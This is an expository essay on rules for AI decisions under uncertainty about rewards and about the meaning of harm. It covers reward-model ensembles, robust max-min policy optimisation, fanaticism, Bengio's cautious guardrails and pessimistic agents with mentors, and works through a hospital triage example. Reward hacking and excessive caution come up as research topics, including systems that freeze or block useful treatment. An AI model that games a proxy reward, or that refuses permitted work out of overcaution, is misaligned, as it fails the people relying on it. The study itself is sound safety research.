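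Adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores for a question can also change which answer has the best minimum, although it doesn't affect how the mean ranks the answers. If the model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same question, its scores fit the data equally well whatever the constant is. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training that pulled the scores towards zero. The triage table has the same weakness, since adding 20 to every score in the worse-off column changed the worst-case rule's choice but not the averaging rule's.

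### How much is another judge worth?

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for what an ensemble loses when its members make similar errors. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean is as large as it would be with

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

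An agent can't find errors that all the judges share by looking at where they disagree. If every judge overrates an answer by 10 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 10 points better and every judge had scored it correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

They also compared ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems, where the correct answer serves as the outside evidence. For each of 120 test problems, the judges chose among 32 attempts by a small language model. The minimum and the variance penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, and the mean for 12. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 44. The difference between the rules is far too small to favour any of them, though the full panel did slightly better than single judges. Only about 3% of the model's attempts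 were correct, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when simulated human raters do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, with the largest reduction in simple grid worlds. But the method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, and Eisenstein and colleagues found flaws that every ensemble member shared.

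Caution at one stage of training can also cause problems at a later one. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model closer to its starting point during offline training can lead to more reward hacking in later online training, although developers usually assume it leads to less.

### Planning for every reward that fits the proxy

An ensemble protects the agent only against errors that at least one member avoids. A more ambitious approach considers every reward function that fits what the designers know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an early form of this, inverse reward design, in 2017. Their agent treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the situations she had in mind. If she was thinking of a robot crossing grass and dirt, her reward function is little evidence about lava, and on some plausible readings lava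 is terrible. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reading goes around the lava.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe the plausible rewards with a single number, r. The agent has a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving that the designers want to improve on. It never sees the true reward, but assumes that it has a correlation of r with the proxy over the reference policy's behaviour.

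To simplify the formulas, put the proxy on a scale where it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The set of plausible rewards then contains every function R for which

- the average of R is 0;
- the average of R² is 1;
- the average of R × proxy is r,

with all averages taken over what the reference policy does. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over this set is highest. This is the maximin rule, applied to whole policies.

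The set is infinite, but the worst case has an exact formula. Every R in the set equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some other function that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst such function gives low rewards to whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy. The lowest expected reward is therefore

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the new policy's expected proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If r is how often the new policy takes a given action in a given situation, divided by how often the reference policy does, then χ² is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour.

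Suppose the reference policy takes four actions equally often, the proxy gives 1 to the first two and −1 to the others, and r is 0.8. A policy that splits its time equally between the first two actions has P = 1 and χ² = 1, so its worst expected reward is 0.8. A policy that always takes the first action also has P = 1, but its χ² is 3, so its worst expected reward is 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05. The formula penalises the second policy because it relies entirely on the proxy being accurate for one action.

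The reference policy's expected reward is 0 on this scale. So the formula also gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves, as long as the true reward is in the set and the new policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments.

- In Traffic, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The true reward includes commute time, which the proxy replaces with speed.
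- In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In Glucose, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy measures the patient's expected costs, and the true reward measures the risk to health.
- In Tomato, the agent waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the RLHF environment, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.

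The main baseline was occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with more thorough training of the network that estimates χ². The "linear" version of their own method is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The first table shows the average true reward, where higher is better. Dashes mark combinations that Liu and colleagues didn't report.

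| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, more training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

The second table shows the lowest expected reward over the set, on the scale where the reference policy gets 0. It leaves out actions that the reference policy never took.

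| Environment | r | ORPO | ORPO, more training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| RLHF | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min earns a higher true reward than ORPO in Pandemic and Glucose and a lower one in the other three environments. Liu and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. By that definition, the only policy in the first table that hacks is ORPO's in Pandemic. Max-min avoids hacking there, but so does ORPO with more training, by nearly the same margin. Estimating χ² accurately may therefore have mattered more in Pandemic than the max-min objective. In the RLHF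 environment, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of an ensemble of five reward models, which reached 16.12, lower than either method.

The gains in the second table are huge, but the max-min policies were trained for exactly this score. Also, no reward that a person might have intended would give a worst case of minus five million standard deviations. The set includes such rewards because a reward can be extreme for an action that the reference policy almost never takes and still have the right average and correlation. The linear version rules out most of them and got a higher true reward than plain max-min in both environments where it ran. This suggests that much of the true reward lost to caution is lost by guarding against rewards nobody would want.

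The bigger problem is that someone has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each environment, and they give full results for the four environments other than RLHF. In those four, max-min got a higher true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of 36 cases. In Traffic it did so only at r = 0.3 and 0.4, and in Tomato its true reward fell from 8.24 to 0.16 as r rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues picked r mainly by the worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward, and the values they picked worked well in these environments. But each r defines a different set, so the scores don't all measure worst-case performance over the same set. They also suggest estimating r from a sample of cases with known true rewards, or choosing the policy whose largest regret over the possible values of r is smallest.

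The correlation also puts no constraint on the reward for actions that the reference policy never takes, so their worst case is unlimited. In theory this keeps the agent away from them, but a network has to recognise that an action is new, and Liu and colleagues suspect that theirs may have missed some in Pandemic and Glucose. Avoiding new actions is also a problem for designers who want a triage system to find better treatments, because it rules out any treatment that no doctor has tried, however good it is.

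### Do interpretations of harm fail in different places?

As with reward models, combining several measures of harm helps to the extent that they fail on different acts. The worst-case rule benefits more from this than averaging does, but it also raises more false alarms. The reward models in an ensemble all predict the same thing, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. Interpretations of harm, however, can disagree even when every score is correct. For example, full treatment can score 0 on the worse-off interpretation and 90 on the consent interpretation.

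Three interpretations therefore provide less protection than three measures of the same thing. If the consent measure misses a violation, the other two won't detect it, because they don't measure consent. That is how option D in the first section, full treatment after a mumbled "yes", got a consent score of 0 and won under both rules.

A second measure of consent would help, such as whether she can explain what the treatment involves. Suppose D scores 90 on this. If the system takes the higher of the two consent scores, D has a mean harm of 15, the same as simply treating her, and the worst-case rule picks waiting again. If it takes the mean of the two, which is 45, D's overall mean is 10.5 and the averaging rule still picks it. So even designers who want to average across interpretations have good reason to use the worst score among measures of the same interpretation.

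The second measure has to fail on different acts from the first. If both depend on what the patient says, someone who coaches her can fool both. Several worse-off measures with slightly different baselines may all use the same causal model and so share its mistakes.

Interpretations with very different philosophical motivations can still miss the same harm. Suppose the worse-off and bad-state measures both use the same monitor to detect pain. Heavy sedation could then make a patient look comfortable on both, whatever else it did to her. The two measures might agree closely on ordinary patients, and their scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Staff could find it by examining sedated patients directly, just as Afrin and Shihab could check their judges against the correct answers.

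## Which interpretations should be allowed to count?

Adding another measure of harm can close a gap that a searching agent would find. It can also change the agent's choice for a bad reason if hardly anyone believes the new measure is right. Suppose the triage system adds a fourth interpretation, the abandonment interpretation, on which withholding help from a patient is one of the worst things a hospital can do to her, however well she recovers. The system gives this interpretation a credence of 0.01 and reduces the other credences in proportion.

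| Option | Worse-off (0.594) | Bad-state (0.297) | Consent (0.099) | Abandonment (0.01) | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full treatment now | 0 | 20 | 90 | 0 | 14.9 | 90 |
| B: wait and ask | 30 | 30 | 0 | 95 | 27.7 | 95 |
| C: partial treatment now | 10 | 45 | 25 | 20 | 22.0 | 45 |

The averaging rule still picks full treatment. The worst-case rule switches from waiting to partial treatment, and would do so however small the new interpretation's credence was. If the new interpretation also gave partial treatment a score of 95, the worst-case rule would pick full treatment. So someone who controls one place on the list can make a worst-case system choose any of the three options.

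The averaging rule is harder to influence this way if every score stays between 0 and 100. Adding an interpretation that scores full treatment at 100 and the other options at 0 changes which option is selected only if the interpretation's credence is above about 0.065. But if scores are unlimited, a credence of 0.01 is enough once the score for full treatment passes about 693. An opponent of an averaging system therefore has reason to inflate a scale, which the normalisation methods described earlier are meant to prevent.

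### When a tiny credence settles the choice

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define it formally in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* and illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a person has collapsed and will die unless the robot controls the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. A utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. Under a deontological theory, the robot has an absolute duty to the person it can see.

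| Room | Utilitarian (0.99) | Deontological (0.01) | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −10,000 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −1,000 |

Higher numbers are better here, and the robot goes right under both averaging and maximin. The theory with 99% of the credence does not affect either result.

If two theories with equal credence disagree symmetrically about the rooms, it seems perfectly reasonable for a third with a credence of only 0.01 to break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a systematic weakness of a rule, rather than as any case where a theory with little credence settles a choice. They call a group of theories dominant if the rule ranks the options the same way with only that group as with all the theories, and differently without the group. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options you start with,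 you can add theories with a total credence of at most k that become dominant. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5 is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager.

They prove that averaging and maximin are both Pascalian. For averaging, you add a theory that ranks the options in some new order and puts very large gaps between them. The means in the original triage table differ by at most 12 points, so a theory with a credence of 0.01 decides the whole ranking if it separates each option from the next by 1,200 points. For maximin, you add a theory that scores every option below the lowest score any other theory gives. Its scores are then always the minimum, so its ranking is the final one. (The printed proof for maximin mislabels the best option, but the idea works.)

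The theorem puts the two rules in the same class, but a single theory can dominate maximin more easily than it can dominate an average. The lower a theory's credence, the larger the scores it needs to dominate an average. It can dominate maximin at any credence if its harm scores are slightly higher than every other theory's. On the triage scale, scores between 91 and 93 would be enough. Limiting harm scores to 100 therefore protects the averaging rule but does very little to protect maximin.

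The robot isn't obviously making a mistake, either. If the numbers are on a common scale, going left is better by 1 point with probability 0.99 and worse by 9,000 points with probability 0.01. People who buy fire insurance accept worse terms to avoid an unlikely large loss. The complaint is stronger if credences measure how many people accept a theory, as they do for Szabo and colleagues, because then 1% of the public overrules the other 99% by using bigger numbers. Either way, the 10,000 is the figure that most needs defending. Szabo and colleagues describe it as a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation.

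### Trimming the extremes

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. For each option, the k-trimmed mean drops the theories that give the lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, does the same for the highest scores, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. This rule is fanatical only for credences above k. The weighted median uses the middle score, with at most half the credence on either side. It isn't fanatical at all, because if one theory has more than half the credence, its score is always the median.

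The drawback is that the median ignores how much is at stake. Whenever one theory has more than half the credence, the median equals that theory's score. In the original triage table, the median harms are 0, 30 and 10, which are the scores in the worse-off column, so the system treats the patient. It would still treat her if the consent interpretation scored treatment at a million. The median also gives a poor result for Jane in MacAskill and Ord's example, because it ranks the foie gras and the risotto equally. Szabo and colleagues accept that this drawback may be serious, and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

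Trimming has its own problem, because its result depends on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose the consent interpretation has a credence of 0.2, with the rest split two to one as before, and k is 0.1. The rule can't drop the consent interpretation, so the means are about 23.3 for full treatment, 24 for waiting and 22.3 for partial treatment, and the system gives the patient partial treatment. If someone splits the consent interpretation into two nearly identical versions with a credence of 0.1 each, the rule can drop one of them when it scores full treatment. The trimmed mean for full treatment then falls to about 14, and the system gives her full treatment.

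### Ruling out the implausible

A cut-off is a more direct remedy. The system discards every interpretation whose credence is below some threshold and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. The results for the table with four interpretations are below.

| Cut-off | Interpretations that count | Maximum for A, B and C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | All four | 90, 95, 45 | C (partial) |
| 0.05 | Worse-off, bad-state, consent | 90, 30, 45 | B (wait) |
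| 0.15 | Worse-off, bad-state | 20, 30, 45 | A (treat) |

The cut-off stops an opponent from steering the system with an interpretation that nobody believes. But these thresholds all look defensible, and each leads to a different option.

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies on a cut-off for plausibility. Bengio wants an AI system to consider every interpretation of harm that is plausible given everything people have written, and to reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. An action that passes this test is safe if the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones.

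*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into theorems. In the paper, a theory predicts the data and gives the probability that an action will cause harm. The theorems allow any definition of harm under which it either happens or doesn't. A theory's posterior is the credence the system gives it after taking the data into account. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the aim is to find an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

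Their first theorem uses the theory with the highest value of

posterior × probability of harm,

which they think of as cautious but still plausible. It assumes that

- the list of theories is countable and contains the true one, with a prior above zero;
- the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- no two theories make the same predictions about the data.

Under these conditions, the true theory almost surely ends up with the highest posterior and stays there. From then on, any theory with a higher product of posterior and probability of harm must give a higher probability of harm, because its posterior is lower. So the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem gives no bound on how much data this takes.

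The resulting bound can be far too high. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and gives an action a 0.2 probability of harm. A second theory has a posterior of 0.15 and gives a probability of 0.9, and a third has a posterior of 0.25 and gives 0.1. Multiplying each posterior by its probability of harm gives 0.12, 0.135 and 0.025. The second theory has the largest product, so the bound is 0.9, while the posterior-weighted average is 0.28. A guardrail that blocks actions above 0.3 would allow this action if it used the average and block it if it used the bound.

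The second theorem drops the last two assumptions, so the data can depend on what has already happened, including the agent's own actions. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and α at 0.1, it keeps the first three. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every moment for every action the system considers.

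This works because the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. The probability that it ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. But if the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the designers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.0005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 2,000 can block an action. The designers also don't know the true theory's prior, because they don't know which theory is true.

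### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has a pattern of ten zeros and ones, and its average reward is the number of positions where its pattern and a hidden pattern both have a one. There are 1,024 possible hidden patterns, all equally likely at first. If a reward is above a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. They tested each guardrail on 10,000 episodes of at most 25 rounds each.

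With α close to 0, the guardrail from the second theorem rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail from the first theorem, whose assumptions this problem violates, was about as cautious as the second with a low α.

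The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst plausible theory to the average. The theorem's guarantee also disappears over most of the range of α. Each pattern starts with a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024. However, the averaging guardrail started with exactly the right prior in this test, which designers can't count on.

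Even a perfect bound on each action's chance of harm can leave a lot of risk. Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail that used the true theory, and it still had a high rate of explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. An agent that takes 25 actions at that limit has about a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the theorems, objects that the guarantee depends on the true theory being on the list. The designers can't check this without already knowing that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is roughly what they wanted the guarantee to show. The commentary adds that if the assumption fails, the bound guarantees nothing. That is true of the bound, but Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. The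 closest theory may still be wrong about harm, even if it predicts nearly everything else well. Infra-Bayesianism tries to handle the non-realizable case, where the true theory isn't on the list, by using vaguer hypotheses.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier designed an agent around a similar cut-off. The agent has a mentor, such as a human expert, who can act in its place, and it chooses each action as follows.

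1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of the total.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.
3. If a model drawn at random from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of zero, it lets the mentor act.

Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, provided that checking for it isn't too complex. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

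(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior of the true model. To see where c comes from, imagine a second model that matches the true one exactly until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, the two models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their credences stays at its starting value, c. If β is high enough, the doom-laden model stays in the set, and the agent avoids the event. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

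Like Bengio and colleagues' bound, this requires a very wide set. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be at least 0.99995 to keep the probability below 5%. The theorem also applies equally to unprecedented cures and unprecedented disasters, so the agent will tend to leave new treatments to the mentor.

The mentor keeps the agent from being useless. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads always gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But these results hold in the limit of infinite time, for an agent that is not computable in general. They also require the agent's models to include the true world and the mentor's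 policy.

### Should higher stakes widen the set?

A fixed cut-off applies the same standard whether the possible harm is a grazed knee or an amputation. The economist Brian Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence a person needs in a probability judgement before she relies on it. She might bet a dollar on a hunch that a coin is fair, but want more evidence before betting her house. In Hill's model, she has a series of nested credal sets. The small sets reflect all her judgements, including the shaky ones, and the large sets reflect only those she is sure of. A cautiousness coefficient determines which set she uses for given stakes, and she can then apply maxmin expected utility to that set.

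For the triage system, we can produce the sets by ε-contamination, where a larger ε gives a wider set. Suppose the designers set ε at 0.3 for our patient, and at 0.1 for a patient with a minor injury whose harm scores are all a tenth as large. By the earlier calculations, the system waits before giving the first patient major treatment but bandages the second without asking. That is close to what a sensible doctor might do. Neither averaging nor a fixed credal set can produce this pair of choices, because dividing every harm score by ten doesn't change what either method chooses.

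Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends this approach as a guide to rational choice under severe uncertainty. Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016) offers a version that doesn't force an answer, in which a person's preference is indeterminate when her confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes. A triage system could treat such indeterminacy as a reason to call a doctor.

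The stakes also depend on the interpretation of harm. For our patient, the gap between the best and worst options is 30 points on the worse-off interpretation and 90 on the consent interpretation. If the system uses the largest gap on the list, adding an extreme interpretation makes the stakes look higher and widens the set of interpretations that count, even if the extreme one never enters that set. If the system uses the average gap, the credences it was unsure about help determine how much it trusts those same credences. Hill's rule gives designers a good reason to vary the cut-off between cases, but they must still choose how caution rises with the stakes.

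### Can data decide which meanings stay?

Cut-offs would be less arbitrary if evidence gradually removed the wrong interpretations. Bengio hopes for something similar, in which the system starts with a prior that favours short descriptions and the data then eliminate most hypotheses. This can work when hypotheses make different predictions, but rival meanings of harm may make the same ones, so the data may not eliminate the wrong meanings.

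Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories about when a signal appears. Under one, it appears when harm has occurred, and under the other, when someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories fit the data equally well, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the records ever fail, the data favour the wrong theory. A small enough α very probably keeps both theories in the set until then, so if the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can avoid tampering even once. In this case, the worst-case approach has an advantage over committing to whichever theory currently looks best.

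The same fact makes the cut-off arbitrary for interpretations of harm. A strict version of the consent interpretation counts any treatment without actual agreement as harm, while a lenient version makes an exception for unconscious patients who haven't refused. If all the hospital's records concern conscious patients, no number of them will change the ratio between the two versions' credences. Suppose the versions have a combined credence of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05, and two teams apply this rule to the same evidence. A team that began by favouring the strict version three to two gives it 0.06, keeps it, and builds a system that waits when a patient is unconscious. A team that began with the opposite ratio gives it 0.04, drops it, and builds a system that treats her. The lenient version doesn't affect the worst case for either team, because it scores every option for this patient at 0.

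A prior that favours short descriptions would settle the dispute by simplicity, which is as poor a guide to the meaning of harm here as it was for infra-Bayesian agents. If Bengio's prior halves with each extra bit of description and the exception takes ten bits to state, the strict version starts with 1,024 times the weight of the lenient one. Bengio also expects published theories to get a higher prior, since a reference is shorter than a full statement. This might let someone raise the prior of an interpretation of harm by publishing it.

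If the records included judgements about unconscious patients, the two versions would predict different things. The system would then be learning how the people who made those judgements use the word "harm". As with surveys, that is evidence about what harm is only if the designers decide to treat it that way.

With a cut-off, the decision can again depend on how the interpretations are divided, a problem that the pure worst-case rule avoided. Splitting the consent interpretation into two versions with a credence of 0.05 each puts both below a cut-off of 0.06, and the system treats the patient. Keeping the top interpretations up to a total share β, as Cohen and Hutter do with models, doesn't solve this. If β is 0.85, the consent interpretation drops out because the worse-off and bad-state interpretations already cover 0.9 between them. But if someone splits the worse-off interpretation into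 ten versions with a credence of 0.06 each, the consent interpretation becomes the second most credible, so it returns to the set and the system waits.

### If everything might be harm

Critics of Bengio's proposal argue that an agent that respects every possible definition of harm would be safe but useless, because every action is harmful under some definition. The designers therefore need a set of definitions that includes the true one and still lets the agent act, and the critics doubt that finding such a set is much easier than finding the true definition. Excluding definitions with low credence won't always remove the overly restrictive ones. For example, "Harm is whatever people wouldn't understand" is short and fits many past cases, so it could receive substantial credence, yet it would block most of the useful things a very capable system could do.

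Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. They note that under some simple theories, harmless actions might still count as harmful however much data the system collects.

One reply is that a system can sometimes freeze and still be useful, for instance in research, where it can usually wait. But its developers may lower the caution setting until it acts. The reply is also little help in a hospital, because freezing there amounts to option B, which is harm under both the worse-off and bad-state interpretations.

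A guardrail can allow for this by comparing each action with doing nothing. The one in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, blocks an action only if it raises the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system abstained. If a patient has a 50% chance of harm when left alone, a treatment with a 40% chance would pass, whereas an absolute limit of 10% would block it. The paper's guardrail uses a single predicted probability, which approximates an average over hypotheses, rather than the most alarming hypothesis in a set. Its safety argument is explicitly relative to what the system could reasonably predict from its data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

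The other reply, which Bengio and colleagues suggest, is to use a mentor like Cohen and Hutter's. When the mentor does something that a model predicts will be disastrous and the rewards continue, the agent learns that the model was wrong. This would correct many of a triage system's false predictions that treatment will hurt patients, but it wouldn't rule out the strict consent interpretation. Even if a doctor treated a thousand unconscious patients and they all recovered, that wouldn't contradict the claim that she harmed them all. Her example counts against that claim only if the designers have already decided that what doctors do is evidence of what harm is.

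## Are there workable rules between the average and the worst case?

A cut-off limits the influence of far-fetched interpretations by excluding some of them, much as the trimmed mean and the median exclude extreme scores. Other rules keep every interpretation and change how the system combines the scores. Most of these rules come from economics, statistics or finance, where the uncertainty is usually about facts.

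### Minimising regret

An option's regret under an interpretation is its harm score minus the lowest score any available option gets under that interpretation. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule is meant to keep unavoidable harm from counting against an option.

| Option | Worse-off | Bad-state | Consent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full treatment now | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
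| B: wait and ask | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| C: partial treatment now | 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

So the system gives partial treatment. The rule ignores credences and has no free parameter. Like averaging, it needs comparable units but not comparable levels, because adding 20 to every score in one column leaves the regrets unchanged.

Under minimax regret, however, the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose a surgeon proposes option E, an operation that would leave the patient healthy and comfortable but permanently dull an exceptional mind. E scores 95 on the worse-off interpretation, 0 on the bad-state interpretation and 100 on the consent interpretation. Nobody would choose E, and its largest regret is 100. But it lowers the best bad-state score from 20 to 0, which raises the largest regret of partial treatment to 45. The largest regret of waiting stays at 30, so the system now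 waits instead of giving partial treatment.

Someone who controls the list of options can exploit this. Suppose all three original options are available and the system plans to wait. It will accept 2 extra points of harm to switch to partial treatment, since 27 is less than 30. If full treatment then becomes unavailable, the regrets change, and the system will accept another 2 points to switch back to waiting. It ends up with its original plan and 4 more points of harm under every interpretation.

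A less extreme version uses credences. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) defines an option's regret as the most that the agent could expect to gain by swapping it for another option, under any distribution in a credal set. With the ε-contamination sets from earlier, a triage system that minimises this regret gives full treatment until ε reaches about 0.23 and partial treatment after that. It never waits, whereas the worst-case rule with the same sets waits once ε passes 0.25.

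### Weighing the worst against the best

A person who finds the worst-case rule too gloomy might also give some weight to the best case. If w is the weight on the worst case, an option's score is

w × highest harm + (1 − w) × lowest harm.

Economists usually call this alpha-maxmin. Writers disagree about whether α should weight the best case or the worst, and Buchak puts it on the best. The scores are 90w for full treatment, 30w for waiting and 10 + 35w for partial treatment, so the system chooses waiting whenever w is above 0. The rule ignores the credences and every score between the two extremes, and for this patient it gives the same answer as the pure worst-case rule.

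The credences matter again if the agent weighs the highest and lowest expected values over a credal set. In Buchak's beach example, if the chance of hot weather could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected utility of the trip ranges from 3.3 to 4.7. An agent that puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case and 0.25 on the best values the trip at 3.65. For the triage patient with ε at 0.2, a weight of 1 on the worst case leads to partial treatment, but a weight of 0.5 leads to full treatment. The designers therefore have to justify both the weight w and ε.

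Giving weight to the best case also removes the pure worst-case rule's protection against sure loss. Suppose option X scores 40, 40 and 90 on three interpretations, and option Y scores 0, 90 and 90. With w at 0.5, X is worth 65 and Y is worth 45, so a system that holds Y will pay to swap it for X. If the system then learns that the third interpretation is wrong, X is worth 40 and Y is still worth 45, so it will pay again to swap back. If the third interpretation is right, both options score 90 and the system has gained nothing from its first payment.

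### Averaging only the bad cases

Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, averages an option's harm over the part of the credence where the option does worst. The calculation for the worst 20% is as follows.

- For full treatment, half of the 20% comes from the consent interpretation (90) and half from the bad-state interpretation (20), for an average of 55.
- For waiting, all of it comes from interpretations that score 30.
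- For partial treatment, all of it comes from the bad-state interpretation, which scores 45.

So the system waits. The free parameter is the share of credence, which runs from nearly 0 (the worst case) to 100% (the average). The system waits when the share is below 50%, gives full treatment when it is above 50%, and never chooses partial treatment.

This rule is maxmin expected utility with a particular credal set. Averaging over the worst 20% is equivalent to letting a pessimist multiply any credence by up to five, as long as the total stays at 1. An interpretation with very little credence therefore still gets little weight. The abandonment interpretation, which had a credence of 0.01 and scored waiting at 95, raises the figure for waiting only from 30 to about 33. The system still waits, whereas under the pure worst-case rule it switched to partial treatment. However, the credal set isn't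 generally rectangular, so a trader can exploit the agent as described earlier.

### Making pessimism expensive

ε-contamination and expected shortfall limit how far a pessimist can shift the weights. The entropic rule lets him shift them as far as he likes but charges him for it. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how far his weights q are from the credences p:

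KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

This is 0 when the weights equal the credences. If hᵢ is an option's harm under interpretation i and the price is 1/θ per unit of divergence, the option's score is the most that the pessimist can achieve:

the maximum, over all q, of Σ qᵢhᵢ − (1/θ) Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

We can find it in three steps.

1. At the best weights, moving a little weight from one interpretation to another gains him nothing. So hᵢ − (1/θ) log(qᵢ/pᵢ) has the same value for every interpretation.
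2. It follows that qᵢ = pᵢ exp(θhᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of pᵢ exp(θhᵢ) over all the interpretations.
3. Substituting this into the expression in step 1 gives (1/θ) log Z. The score is a weighted average of that same value, so it is also (1/θ) log Z.

A higher θ means more caution. As θ approaches 0, the score approaches the mean, and as θ grows without limit, it approaches the maximum.

| θ | A: full treatment | B: wait | C: partial treatment | Choice |
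|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.3 | 27.4 | 23.3 | A |
| 0.02 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 24.6 | C |
| 0.05 | 46.9 | 28.4 | 28.6 | B |

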